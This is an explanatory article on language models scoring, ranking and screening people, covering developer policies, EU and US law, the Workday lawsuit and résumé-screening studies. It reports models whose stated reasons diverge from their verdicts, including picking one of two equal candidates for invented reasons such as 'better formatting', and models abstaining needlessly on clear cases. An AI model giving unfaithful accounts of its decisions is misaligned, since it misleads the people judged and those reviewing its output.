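# How a language model should behave when asked to judge people consequentially

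## What it means for a language model to judge a person

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on these models. People mostly use them to draft, summarise and look things up, but sometimes ask them to judge someone else. A teacher uploads a final-exam essay with the marking scheme and asks for a grade out of 100. A recruiter's software sends a résumé and a job description and asks for a yes or no. A manager pastes in a page of notes on five employees, says the budget covers four, and asks whom to dismiss.

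The teacher, the software and the manager all request a consequential judgement, meaning a score, ranking, verdict or recommendation about a particular person that can affect their job, education, money, housing, care, legal status or liberty. Laws and company policies define this category in different ways. Those who request the judgement are the requesters, and the student, the applicant and the five employees are the judged persons. The recruiter's employer is also a deployer, an organisation that builds the model into its own process and acts on the output.

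Requests to judge a person differ from most of what models do because the person being judged is usually absent from the conversation. Someone who asks for a recipe and gets a bad one will find out when they cook it, but an applicant whom the model marked "no" may never learn that a model read the résumé or which line counted against it, and so has no chance to correct a mistake. The model also usually has only the text that the requester supplies. If a manager's notes on five employees leave out that one of them spent the spring on sick leave, the model will compare that person's output with everyone else's without accounting for the leave.

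### From prompt to verdict

A language model receives text, called its prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a short word or part of a longer one) that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose the recruiter's software requires a one-word reply, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. The system normally picks between them at random with those probabilities, so if the software sends the same résumé twice, the chance that the two verdicts differ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the chance falls to 9.5%. The recruiter can't tell from a one-word "yes" which probabilities produced it.

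Deployers can often reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature until the system always picks the most likely token. This makes the verdict nearly repeatable, though no sounder, and tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change it in a close case. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and a chance difference early in that reasoning can change the verdict.

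Any change to the prompt can shift the probabilities of a model's answers, including a reworded instruction or a different order of candidates. The format of the answer also matters. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave résumés to four models and tested six formats: pass/fail decisions, graded categories, numerical scores, qualification-by-qualification rubrics, comparisons of two candidates, and ranked lists. Scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did, and the order of the two résumés in a comparison significantly affected which one the model picked. The reasons the models gave also often diverged from their decisions, so a model's explanation of a decision is poor evidence of how it reached that decision.

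The teacher and the manager are working in a chat, so they can read the whole reply, notice a hedge and ask about it. The recruiter's software is part of an automated pipeline, where a program assembles the prompt, sends it and extracts part of the reply. If the model writes "yes, though the résumé does not show whether the licence is current", a program that looks only for "yes" or "no" stores the "yes" and drops the rest.

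The deployer decides how the model's judgment is used. In the screening system that Roy and colleagues describe, a pass/fail recommendation may require human approval, while ratings of single qualifications may feed into a rule that selects candidates automatically. Even when a recruiter makes the final decision, the screening can influence which applications get any attention.

### Reliability, validity, calibration and coverage

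A model is reliable if it gives the same case the same judgement when someone repeats, rewords or reorders it. If the teacher submits the essay on Monday and gets 78, then submits it again on Tuesday and gets 69, the grading is unreliable.

A judgement can be perfectly reliable and still worthless. A model that gives every long essay a high mark will do so on Monday and on Tuesday. What it lacks is validity: whether the judgement tracks what it is supposed to measure and ignores what it should ignore. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, split the idea in two. Criterion validity requires that job-relevant qualifications influence the choice, and discriminant validity requires that irrelevant characteristics do not. They then give each half a rule that a tester can check:

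- If one candidate has every relevant qualification the other has, and at least one more, the screener should choose that candidate.
- If the two have identical relevant qualifications, the screener should treat them as equal, whatever their names or hobbies.

The second rule can be checked with a paired test, which changes one feature of a case, such as the name, and checks whether the judgement changes. Both rules are minimum conditions. One real applicant seldom has every qualification that another has. If one has the degree and the other has five more years in the job, the rules don't determine which to prefer. A model that follows both rules could still choose badly among most real candidates.

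A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model states 80% confidence in each of its verdicts on 100 résumés and about 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident, and a recruiter who relies on the stated figure will check too few cases. Even good calibration may not help the recruiter decide which verdicts to check, because a model that is right 70% of the time can be well calibrated by stating 70% confidence in every verdict.

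Coverage is the share of cases on which the model gives a verdict. A model that receives 200 applications for housing support and decides 150 of them has a coverage of 75%. Accuracy means little without coverage, since a model can look very accurate by deciding only the easy cases.

### The responses open to a model

A verdict is one of several things a model can return. The table applies the main options to the opening examples.

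| Response | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Gives the judgement | Marks the essay 78 under the marking scheme |
| Answer with stated uncertainty | Gives the judgement and how far to trust it | Puts the essay between 70 and 80, because one criterion allows two readings |
| Ask for more | Requests the missing material first | Asks whether the applicant holds the licence that the job requires |
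| Abstain | Gives no verdict on the case and says why | Reports that the manager's notes cover different months for different people and support no comparison |
| Refer | Passes the case to a human reviewer, with or without a provisional view | Sends the essay to a second examiner with a provisional mark of 64 |
| Decline | Refuses the task itself | Will not name a person to dismiss, but offers to help set out fair criteria |

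Abstaining and declining can look the same to the requester, but the reasons differ. A model abstains because of something about the particular case, often because it has insufficient evidence, meaning that the material shows neither that the person meets a criterion nor that they fail it. It would answer if it had enough evidence. A model declines because it should not do the task at all, regardless of how much evidence it has.

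Referral makes sense only if there is somebody to refer the case to. Human review here means that a qualified person examines the case and has the authority and information to change the outcome. A colleague who clicks "approve" on a list of names is not doing human review.

The deployer partly decides which responses are available. A yes/no field, for example, doesn't let the model answer "cannot tell". Castleman and colleagues model a screener that may pick either of two candidates or abstain, and they note that many real systems don't allow abstention. If the candidates are equally qualified, a screener forced to choose can't base its choice on their qualifications, and an auditor can ask only that each demographic group win about half the time over many such pairs. The model's developer also influences which responses are available, through a specification, a written statement of how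 the model is meant to behave, which the developer uses to train and test it.

### How widely organisations use models to judge people

Survey figures on AI at work differ so much that a single number is nearly useless without an explanation of how it was calculated. A comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026) lists AI adoption among US firms as 18% in a December 2025 survey and 78% in a November 2025 survey. The lower figure counts every firm equally, while the higher one weights firms by employment, so a large employer counts far more than a small one.

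Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Census Bureau survey behind the lower figure. About 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of roughly 10%. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and weighting by employment raises that share only to 32%. Human resources was not among the three most common functions, which were sales and marketing, strategy, and IT.

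In December 2025, the US professional body SHRM surveyed HR professionals from its own research panel and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. These figures are approximate because the data are unweighted and SHRM gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, a 2026 hiring experiment with 1,725 participants, 36.3% reported using AI for HR purposes at least weekly and 26.2% reported never using it for them.

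Neither source specifically counts judgements of people. Much of the recruiting use that SHRM recorded is routine work such as extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews, so 27% would overestimate the share of organisations that let AI assess applicants. However, Castleman and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters use general-purpose models without their employer's approval, which a survey of what organisations have adopted can miss.

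Vendors report far higher numbers. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. The company, which sells résumé-writing tools, surveyed 1,000 HR employees through an online polling service in March 2026. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) relays what appears to be the same survey and adds that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any human reviews them. The survey is thin evidence for so large a claim, but if the 65% figure were anywhere near right, caveats in AI screening would normally go unread.

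Only a minority of schoolteachers still use AI for grading. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled a probability sample of 545 US teachers in April and May 2026. It found that 62% had used AI for their work, and that 15% of those, or about 9% of all teachers, had used it for grading or written feedback. In March and April 2025, Gallup polled 2,232 US public school teachers from a probability-based panel and found that 16%, apparently of all teachers, used AI for grading at least monthly (Walton Family Foundation, 2025). The two polls asked different questions, so the lower figure in 2026 is not evidence of a decline.

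The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports that around one in three lower secondary teachers internationally used AI in 2024, and that 26% of those used it to assess or grade. The report's definition of AI covers much more than language models. Ash and Senseman found in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 58% of 2,069 US public school teachers had received no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback.

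Staff assessment is the hardest of the three to measure. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of firms in the United States used software that helps evaluate workers, compared with 35% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. This category includes software that sets targets and keeps leaderboards, and much of it may not use AI, so these figures don't measure the use of language models. Across all six countries, firms were more likely to have tools that reward good performance (23%) than tools that sanction poor performance (14%). A survey like this may also miss managers who paste notes into a chat window and ask whom to dismiss.

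### Wrong verdicts and needless abstention

When one candidate is plainly better, a screener can fail in two ways, which Castleman and colleagues call unjustified selection (picking the weaker candidate) and unjustified abstention (picking neither). In unjustified selection, the better applicant loses the interview, and a confident tone makes it less likely that anyone will check the decision. Unjustified abstention looks safer than it is, because someone still has to decide, usually a person with many other files to review. Human judges also make mistakes, and experiments in several countries have documented their discrimination in hiring.

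Suppose a model decides all 200 applications for housing support and gets 20 wrong. If it instead abstains on the 50 where its confidence is lowest, and 14 of the 20 errors are among those, it makes 6 errors on the 150 it decides. Caseworkers decide the other 50. If they get 10 wrong, total errors fall from 20 to 16, but 50 people wait longer for a decision. If the caseworkers are tired and get 18 wrong, the total rises to 24.

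The outcome also depends on whether the model abstains on the right cases. If it had set aside 50 applications at random, they would have included about 5 of its 20 errors, leaving 15. Even with the better caseworkers, there would then be 25 errors in total, more than the 20 from letting the model decide everything.

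## Recognising when a judgement has consequences

Before a model chooses between answering, hedging and abstaining, it has to work out what kind of request it has received. Most requests to assess someone's work are for ordinary feedback, and the model should simply help, as when a student asks whether a practice essay is clear or a job-seeker asks for a blunt opinion of their own résumé. Other requests are for a consequential judgement that the requester may properly ask for, as long as there are safeguards such as a qualified reviewer and notice to the person being judged. A model should decline a few requests, such as one to drop every applicant over 45, however much evidence it has.

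Developers and legislators have both listed judgements that need safeguards. Their lists overlap a good deal and are a sensible starting point for a model, although they bind the people who build and use the model, not the model itself. Rules for the model belong in its specification.

### Anthropic's high-risk recommendations

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has a more detailed list than OpenAI or Google. Its *Usage Policy* names eleven areas in which a recommendation counts as high-risk. (ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.) Three are legal, medical and financial advice, where the person at risk is usually the one receiving it. The other eight mostly concern decisions about someone else.

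| Area | Recommendations that count as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Employment | Screening, ranking or rejecting candidates; hiring and promotion; setting shifts, hours or pay; evaluating performance; discipline and dismissal |
| Education and credentials | Ranking or rejecting applicants; grading an exam that determines admission, graduation, licensure or certification, unless it is multiple-choice; findings of academic misconduct |
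| Credit | Approving or denying a loan; setting its amount or rate; producing a credit score for such a decision |
| Insurance | Underwriting or pricing a policy; deciding a claim; cancelling cover |
| Housing | Approving, denying or ranking applications; ending a tenancy; starting an eviction or foreclosure |
| Healthcare access | Setting waiting-list priority; deciding eligibility for a treatment or care programme |
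| Public benefits and services | Deciding eligibility for a benefit or essential service, or its amount |
| Legal status and adjudication | Deciding civil, administrative or arbitration cases; determining immigration, asylum or citizenship status |

The recruiter's yes-or-no screening and the manager's question about whom to dismiss both fall under employment. The teacher's exam essay is less clear. Marking it is on the list if the exam determines whether the student graduates. An ordinary end-of-term mark is not on the list, even though it may count towards a university application two years later.

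Anthropic requires two things of anyone who uses its models for these recommendations. First, a qualified person must meaningfully review each recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. This requirement doesn't guarantee that the review will catch mistakes. Second, the user must clearly tell the person being judged that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name the model. Without this notice, the person may not realise there is anything to question.

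The scope of these requirements has changed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed résumé screening and required professional review of decisions "made about an individual". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded business-to-business interactions. On a natural reading, this exempted most résumé screening, because the score goes to an employer and the applicant never sees it. The exemption was odd, since an applicant who never sees the output is the person least able to challenge it. The current policy drops this limit and applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation. The user now owes disclosure to the person the decision is about, whereas the 2024 version mentioned only customers and end users.

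The requirements don't cover general information, help with understanding a decision that a qualified person has already made, or internal drafting, summarising or analysis that isn't itself the final recommendation. A recruiter can ask for a half-page summary of each résumé and then read the résumés herself without triggering the requirements, but they apply if she asks for the best 20 out of 400, whatever she calls the request, because screening and ranking are on the list. Cases between these two are harder. A summary that omits a candidate's strongest job can get the candidate rejected just as surely as a low score can, and nobody has to review the summary.

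Cases where the model applies a fixed rule, formula or algorithm and exercises no judgement about the individual are also excluded. Rejecting any application that arrived after 5 p.m. on 1 March falls under this exclusion, but rejecting any application without relevant experience doesn't, because somebody has to decide what is relevant.

Anthropic also waives human review, where the law permits, for four kinds of decision that wholly favour the person: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval or a reduced amount doesn't qualify. If a benefits office receives 200 applications and the model finds 120 of them fully eligible, the office can pay those 120 immediately and have its caseworkers spend their time on the other 80. The waiver doesn't cover jobs,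 school places or flats, which makes sense because choosing one applicant usually means turning away another. A mistaken benefit payment can still harm the recipient later if the office demands the money back.

### OpenAI's and Google's rules

The *Usage policies* (2026) of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, address similar issues much more briefly. In effect since 20 November, they prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers any decision or other step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, in areas that include education, housing, employment, credit, insurance, essential government services and migration. It doesn't define an adequate review, require anyone to tell the person being judged, or exempt favourable decisions.

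OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), guidance for a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, ruled out automated decisions in such domains "without human involvement". The wording matters because someone who only starts the agent is arguably involved, though it is harder to argue that they have reviewed anything.

Google, the developer of Gemini, has the narrowest rule. In high-risk domains, its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires a human to supervise any automated decision that materially harms someone's rights, so the rule does not cover favourable decisions. The policy's examples of high-risk domains include employment, housing, insurance and social welfare but not education, although the list is only illustrative.

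All three companies would require a person to be involved before an employer rejects an applicant based on a model's assessment. But a model usually can't confirm that this person exists. If a deployer's instructions state that a recruiter will check every result, that is a reason for the model to go ahead with the task, but not to take less care over the answer.

### European law

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. The law firm Cooley summarises the fields as employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Annex III also covers eligibility for public benefits, migration and the administration of justice. In education, it includes systems that decide admission or evaluate learning outcomes, so it covers some classroom grading that Anthropic's list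 leaves out. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes that in credit it covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud.

The duties that come with high-risk status do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Stand-alone systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027, and AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates has until 2 August 2028. From those dates, developers will have to design their systems for human oversight, and organisations that use a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about people will have to tell those people. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing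 personal data to detect bias, which should make some kinds of fairness testing easier.

Lewis Silkin also points out that not every system used in a listed field is high-risk. The Act exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, which resembles Anthropic's exclusion for internal drafting. However, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or reliability. A tool that sorts résumés by date of arrival might therefore be exempt, but one that ranks applicants by suitability almost certainly wouldn't be.

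A system's high-risk status depends on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it could grade an exam. An organisation that uses a general-purpose system for one of the listed purposes can take on the legal duties of a developer. The model may be the same in both cases, and it cannot look up its own legal status.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where an organisation relies on a contract or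 on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder to avoid Article 22 by claiming that a machine only produced a number and a person made the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a bank a score estimating how likely a woman was to repay a loan. The bank refused her the loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left unprotected, because the bank would be responsible for the decision but unable to explain the score, while SCHUFA knew how the score worked but would not count as having decided anything.

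The same reasoning applies to language models. If an employer interviews everyone a model scores 7 or above and almost nobody it scores lower, a score of 6 is in practice a rejection. How much reliance counts as "strongly" is still open to argument. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

### US state rules

US federal law has no equivalent of the AI Act or Article 22. Federal discrimination law does apply to automated hiring, but Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. Disparate impact means that a selection method excludes one group disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it to. Most complaints about biased screening software allege disparate impact, and the states have taken on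 part of the work of addressing them.

Colorado passed the first broad state law on the subject, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Mills describes the reasonable-care duty as Colorado's current standard, but that wording comes from the 2024 act, and the replacement may not have kept it.

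Two California regulators have adopted rules on automated decisions. The Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. The privacy agency's rules cover "significant decisions" about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. By 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for these decisions must start giving people advance notice, a way to opt out (with exceptions) and an explanation on request.

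The privacy agency's rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can therefore avoid them by putting a person in charge of the decision, but only if that person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

According to Mills, since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where the effect is discriminatory. In Connecticut, since 1 October 2026, an employer facing a discrimination claim can't defend itself by saying that an automated tool produced the result. The Connecticut law covers scores, ranks and recommendations that are a "substantial factor" in the decision. This is broader than California's test because it can cover a tool even when a person makes the final choice.

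### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on responsibility for automated screening. Workday sells human resources software with optional features that compare applicants with a job. The plaintiffs call these features algorithmic screening tools. Such tools need not be language models, but the legal questions would be much the same for a language model that gave a yes or no on each résumé.

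Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it, then allowed the central claims to proceed in its July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court held that a software vendor can be liable under federal discrimination law as an agent of the employers who use its software. Mobley had plausibly alleged, but not yet proved, that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday.

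In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. Mobley had "met the low bar" for this step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday then argued that federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view, but Judge Rita Lin rejected it in 2026, HR Dive reported.

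On 22 June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law go ahead, including claims by people who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law Workday is directly responsible for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is also liable. The judge also allowed one plaintiff's argument that a tool can screen people out using proxies for illness, such as a gap for medical leave, without seeing a diagnosis. She dismissed a new race claim because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

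In the latest reported ruling, the court refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 7 July 2026). On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the broader class action that the plaintiffs want. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

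Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 applicants at all. Workday also says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from a rejection alone. But most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so the similarity doesn't show that the tools were harmless either. Testing for harm would require comparing rejection rates by age, with and without the features, and Workday notes that the data obtained so far contain no ages.

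The dispute shows why disclosure matters, whichever side wins. Thousands of people have joined a lawsuit about a judgement without being able to find out whether anyone made it.

### Requests to decline outright

Safeguards help when the task is legitimate and the risk is a wrong answer, but some tasks are objectionable even when the answer is right. If an employer wants to exclude applicants of one religion, a more accurate classifier makes things worse, and a conscientious reviewer would only check that the exclusion was done properly.

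Discrimination of this sort is the clearest case. Anthropic forbids discriminatory practices based on attributes such as race, religion, gender and disability, and employment law in the US and Europe generally does the same. Another case is inferring workers' or students' emotions, which the AI Act has banned since February 2025 except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's policy contains almost the same rule. The 2026 amendments to the Act added only one prohibition, which concerns intimate imagery rather than judging people (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*).

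Rules on scoring people's trustworthiness differ more. The AI Act bans social scoring when it leads to treatment that is disportionate or unrelated to the context in which the behaviour took place. OpenAI bars evaluating individuals based on their social behaviour or personal traits, which taken literally would ban personality tests for job applicants. Anthropic banned trust scores outright in 2024, but its current policy bans them only "without notification or their consent". The current wording is looser, and it isn't clear whether telling people is enough if they object.

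The developers differ more on criminal justice. Anthropic prohibits the use of its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge, arrest, detain, prosecute, sentence or release early. It permits legal research and analysis by courts and police, and it reserves the right to agree different terms with some government customers. OpenAI allows law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved, but not predictions, based solely on profiling or personal traits, that someone will commit a crime. The AI Act has a similar ban and treats many other police uses as high-risk rather than forbidden.

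The case for a complete ban on suggestions is that an error can take away years of someone's liberty, and an official under pressure may find it hard to depart from a recommendation once it is in the file. A fair objection is that the ban goes too far, since human judges and parole boards also make mistakes and a second opinion might catch some of them. A model that follows the ban can still be useful. It declines to say whether a prisoner should get parole, but it can help a defence lawyer argue for the same prisoner's release, because the lawyer wants advocacy and will be responsible for it.

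### When the request does not reveal its purpose

Using these lists requires knowing what the judgement is for. A student who asks for a mark out of 10 on a practice essay can question the mark, ignore it or try again. But an admissions office may send the same essay with the same instruction and reject the applicant based on the reply.

A model used through an API, which lets a company's program send prompts and collect replies, may see only an essay and an instruction to score it from 0 to 10 for structure, evidence and clarity. Suppose 1,000 such prompts arrive, 50 from admissions offices and the rest to give students feedback. Refusing them all would deny feedback to 950 students to protect 50 applicants. If the model instead asks what each score is for, it will usually be asking a program that can't reply.

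The model does better to give a response that suits both purposes. It can score the essay only on the stated criteria and use any free-text field to note that the score is based on a single piece of writing. Where the format allows only a number, the deployer, who knows the purpose, is responsible for the remaining safeguards.

A request usually contains other cues, including whether the requester is asking about themselves or someone else, whether people are competing for a limited number of places, and whether the reply has to be a decision such as "admit" or "reject". Applicant numbers, cut-off scores and deadlines also suggest a real selection process. The following four requests are all borderline, and a different cue settles each one.

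A program sends a personal statement and asks for a score from 1 to 10 "as a university admissions reader would". The prompt also contains a seven-digit applicant number and an instruction that scores below 6 go to a folder named "decline". The folder shows that the score will work as a decision, much as SCHUFA's did, so the model should treat the request as a consequential judgement. Without these details, the request would look like it came from a practice service, since students often ask for such scores. The model should tie the score to the criteria and flag the case for human review if the format permits.

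A manager pastes in her notes on an employee and asks the model to turn them into an annual review with a rating from 1 to 5. Writing up the notes is drafting, which the model can do freely as long as it adds no criticism that the notes don't contain. The rating is an evaluation of the worker's performance that may affect pay or a later dismissal, so it matters who chooses it. If the manager has already decided on a 3 and wants it explained clearly, the judgement is hers. If she leaves it to the model, the model should offer at most a provisional rating, show which notes support it and point out what the notes leave out.

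A benefits office asks the model to apply a rule that a household qualifies for support if it earns less than €1,800 a month and has lived in the city for at least a year. The first file shows earnings of €1,650 and three years' residence, so the model only has to compare numbers. The second file shows the same earnings, but a grown-up son also sends money in some months, and the rule doesn't settle whether that money counts as income. The model should refer a case to a person when two careful clerks could disagree about the result. Anthropic's exclusion for fixed rules would let the office refuse a clear-cut application without review, but Article 22 of the GDPR contains no such exclusion, so an office in the EU may still have to offer the applicant human review.

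The last request comes from a recruiter who uploads 80 résumés and wants a shortlist of ten. He adds that the model should skip anyone who finished university before 2005, because "we want a young team". Ranking the applicants is ordinary work that needs safeguards. The graduation cutoff is the problem, and the recruiter's stated reason is the cue that he is screening by age. Someone who graduated in 2004 at the age of 22 is now about 44, and US federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination. A preference for youth does not make an age limit lawful, although some age limits are, such as a statutory minimum age for serving alcohol.

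The model should decline to apply the filter, tell the recruiter so, and offer to rank all 80 applicants on the requirements of the job. It shouldn't quietly ignore the instruction, because the recruiter would believe he had a filtered list and might act on that belief. It also shouldn't accept the same criterion under another name if he later asks for "digital natives". If the request comes from a program and nobody will read an explanation, the model should return an error or an empty shortlist, which will at least prompt someone to check.

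## How well models screen job applicants

Recruiters have no good set of correct answers against which to check a screening model's accuracy. A model that agrees with a firm's recruiters on 90% of past applicants may have copied their mistakes, including any habit of passing over good applicants from unfamiliar universities. Ratings by outside experts have the same weakness, because the experts make mistakes that a model can copy too.

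A better answer key would be how well each person went on to do the job. However, an employer that hires 20 of 400 applicants sees only how those 20 perform. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the hiring decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. If everyone the firm hired had scored above 85, their performance reviews can't show whether the applicants who scored 60 would have done just as well. The firm could find out by hiring some people without looking at their scores, but that is a lot to ask, so published evidence is scarce. Castleman and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that only one of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments had published validation studies of its models.

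### Pairs of résumés with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues constructed pairs of résumés so that they knew in advance which candidate, if either, was better qualified. They took 186 job descriptions from the recruitment platform Greenhouse, split each into required and preferred qualifications, and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required ones. Removing one, two or three required qualifications gave a weaker candidate, and adding one, two or three preferred ones gave a stronger candidate. For equal pairs, they reworded a copy of the résumé without changing its qualifications, then added names, awards or memberships that suggested a different race or gender. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each generated a set of variants, in case a model favoured résumés it had written.

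Each screener saw two résumés in random order and could pick either one or abstain. The paper measures criterion validity as the share of unequal pairs in which the screener picks the better candidate, so abstaining on an unequal pair counts as a failure. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which the screener abstains. The two scores need to be read together, because a screener that flipped a coin every time would score 50% on the first and 0% on the second, while one that always abstained would score 0% and 100%.

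The table gives criterion validity by the number of qualifications that separate the two candidates. Ranges cover the two sets of résumés.

| Model | One qualification | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% |
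| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The best models were almost always right when the candidates differed by three qualifications. When the difference was only one qualification, even Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 7% to 13% of pairs. The one-qualification test is probably closer to real life, since many applicants for a competitive job differ by about that much.

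Most of these failures were abstentions, which made up 93% of the median model's errors. GPT-5 picked the weaker candidate in about 1% of all unequal pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so in about 18%. Castleman and colleagues argue that abstention is the better error when the stakes are high, because the stronger candidate has not yet lost anything and a person can still review the pair. This holds only if the deployer has someone available to review it.

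Models did worse when the two applicants were equally qualified, and most chose one of them more than 10% of the time. On software engineering résumés, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly abstained in 99% of pairs and GPT-5 in 98%, but GPT-4o mini did so in 72% and Llama 3.1 8B in only 18%. Results also varied by occupation. When the equally qualified applicants were a man and a woman, GPT-5 abstained in 100% of pairs for software engineers but only 66% for wind turbine technicians. In the other third of the technician pairs, it chose men and women equally often, so an audit for gender bias alone would have found nothing wrong, even though those choices had no basis in the qualifications. Some models wrote that the candidates were equal and then cited "better formatting" as the reason for choosing one, though the formatting was much the same.

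The researchers also tested résumés that job-seekers had posted anonymously on Reddit, editing the qualifications in the same way. Criterion validity fell by 9 percentage points on average, and needless abstentions rose by 10. Validity fell from 97% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 94% to 87% for GPT-5 and from 72% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. The sample was small, but lower scores are unsurprising, since real résumés are messier than model-written ones that follow a template.

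Rewording the prompt changed the results a lot for some models and hardly at all for others. When a person rephrased it, Gemma 3 12B fell from 96% to 69% on software engineering pairs, while GPT-5 stayed at 94%. A validation result therefore applies only to the model and prompt that were tested together, and a deployer that edits the prompt needs to test again.

### Newer models

All nine of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 200 job postings, each paired with a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé that the researchers constructed. In the simpler of the paper's two procedures, the model rates the match once from the employer's perspective and once from the applicant's, and the application passes if the two ratings average at least 0.75.

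GPT-5.5 passed 192 of the 200 strong applications, Opus 4.7 passed 189, and neither passed any of the weak ones. Both models did well, but the task was easy because the weak résumés came from unrelated fields of work. Spotting one missing qualification would be much harder. GPT-5.5 had also written the résumés, which may have helped it.

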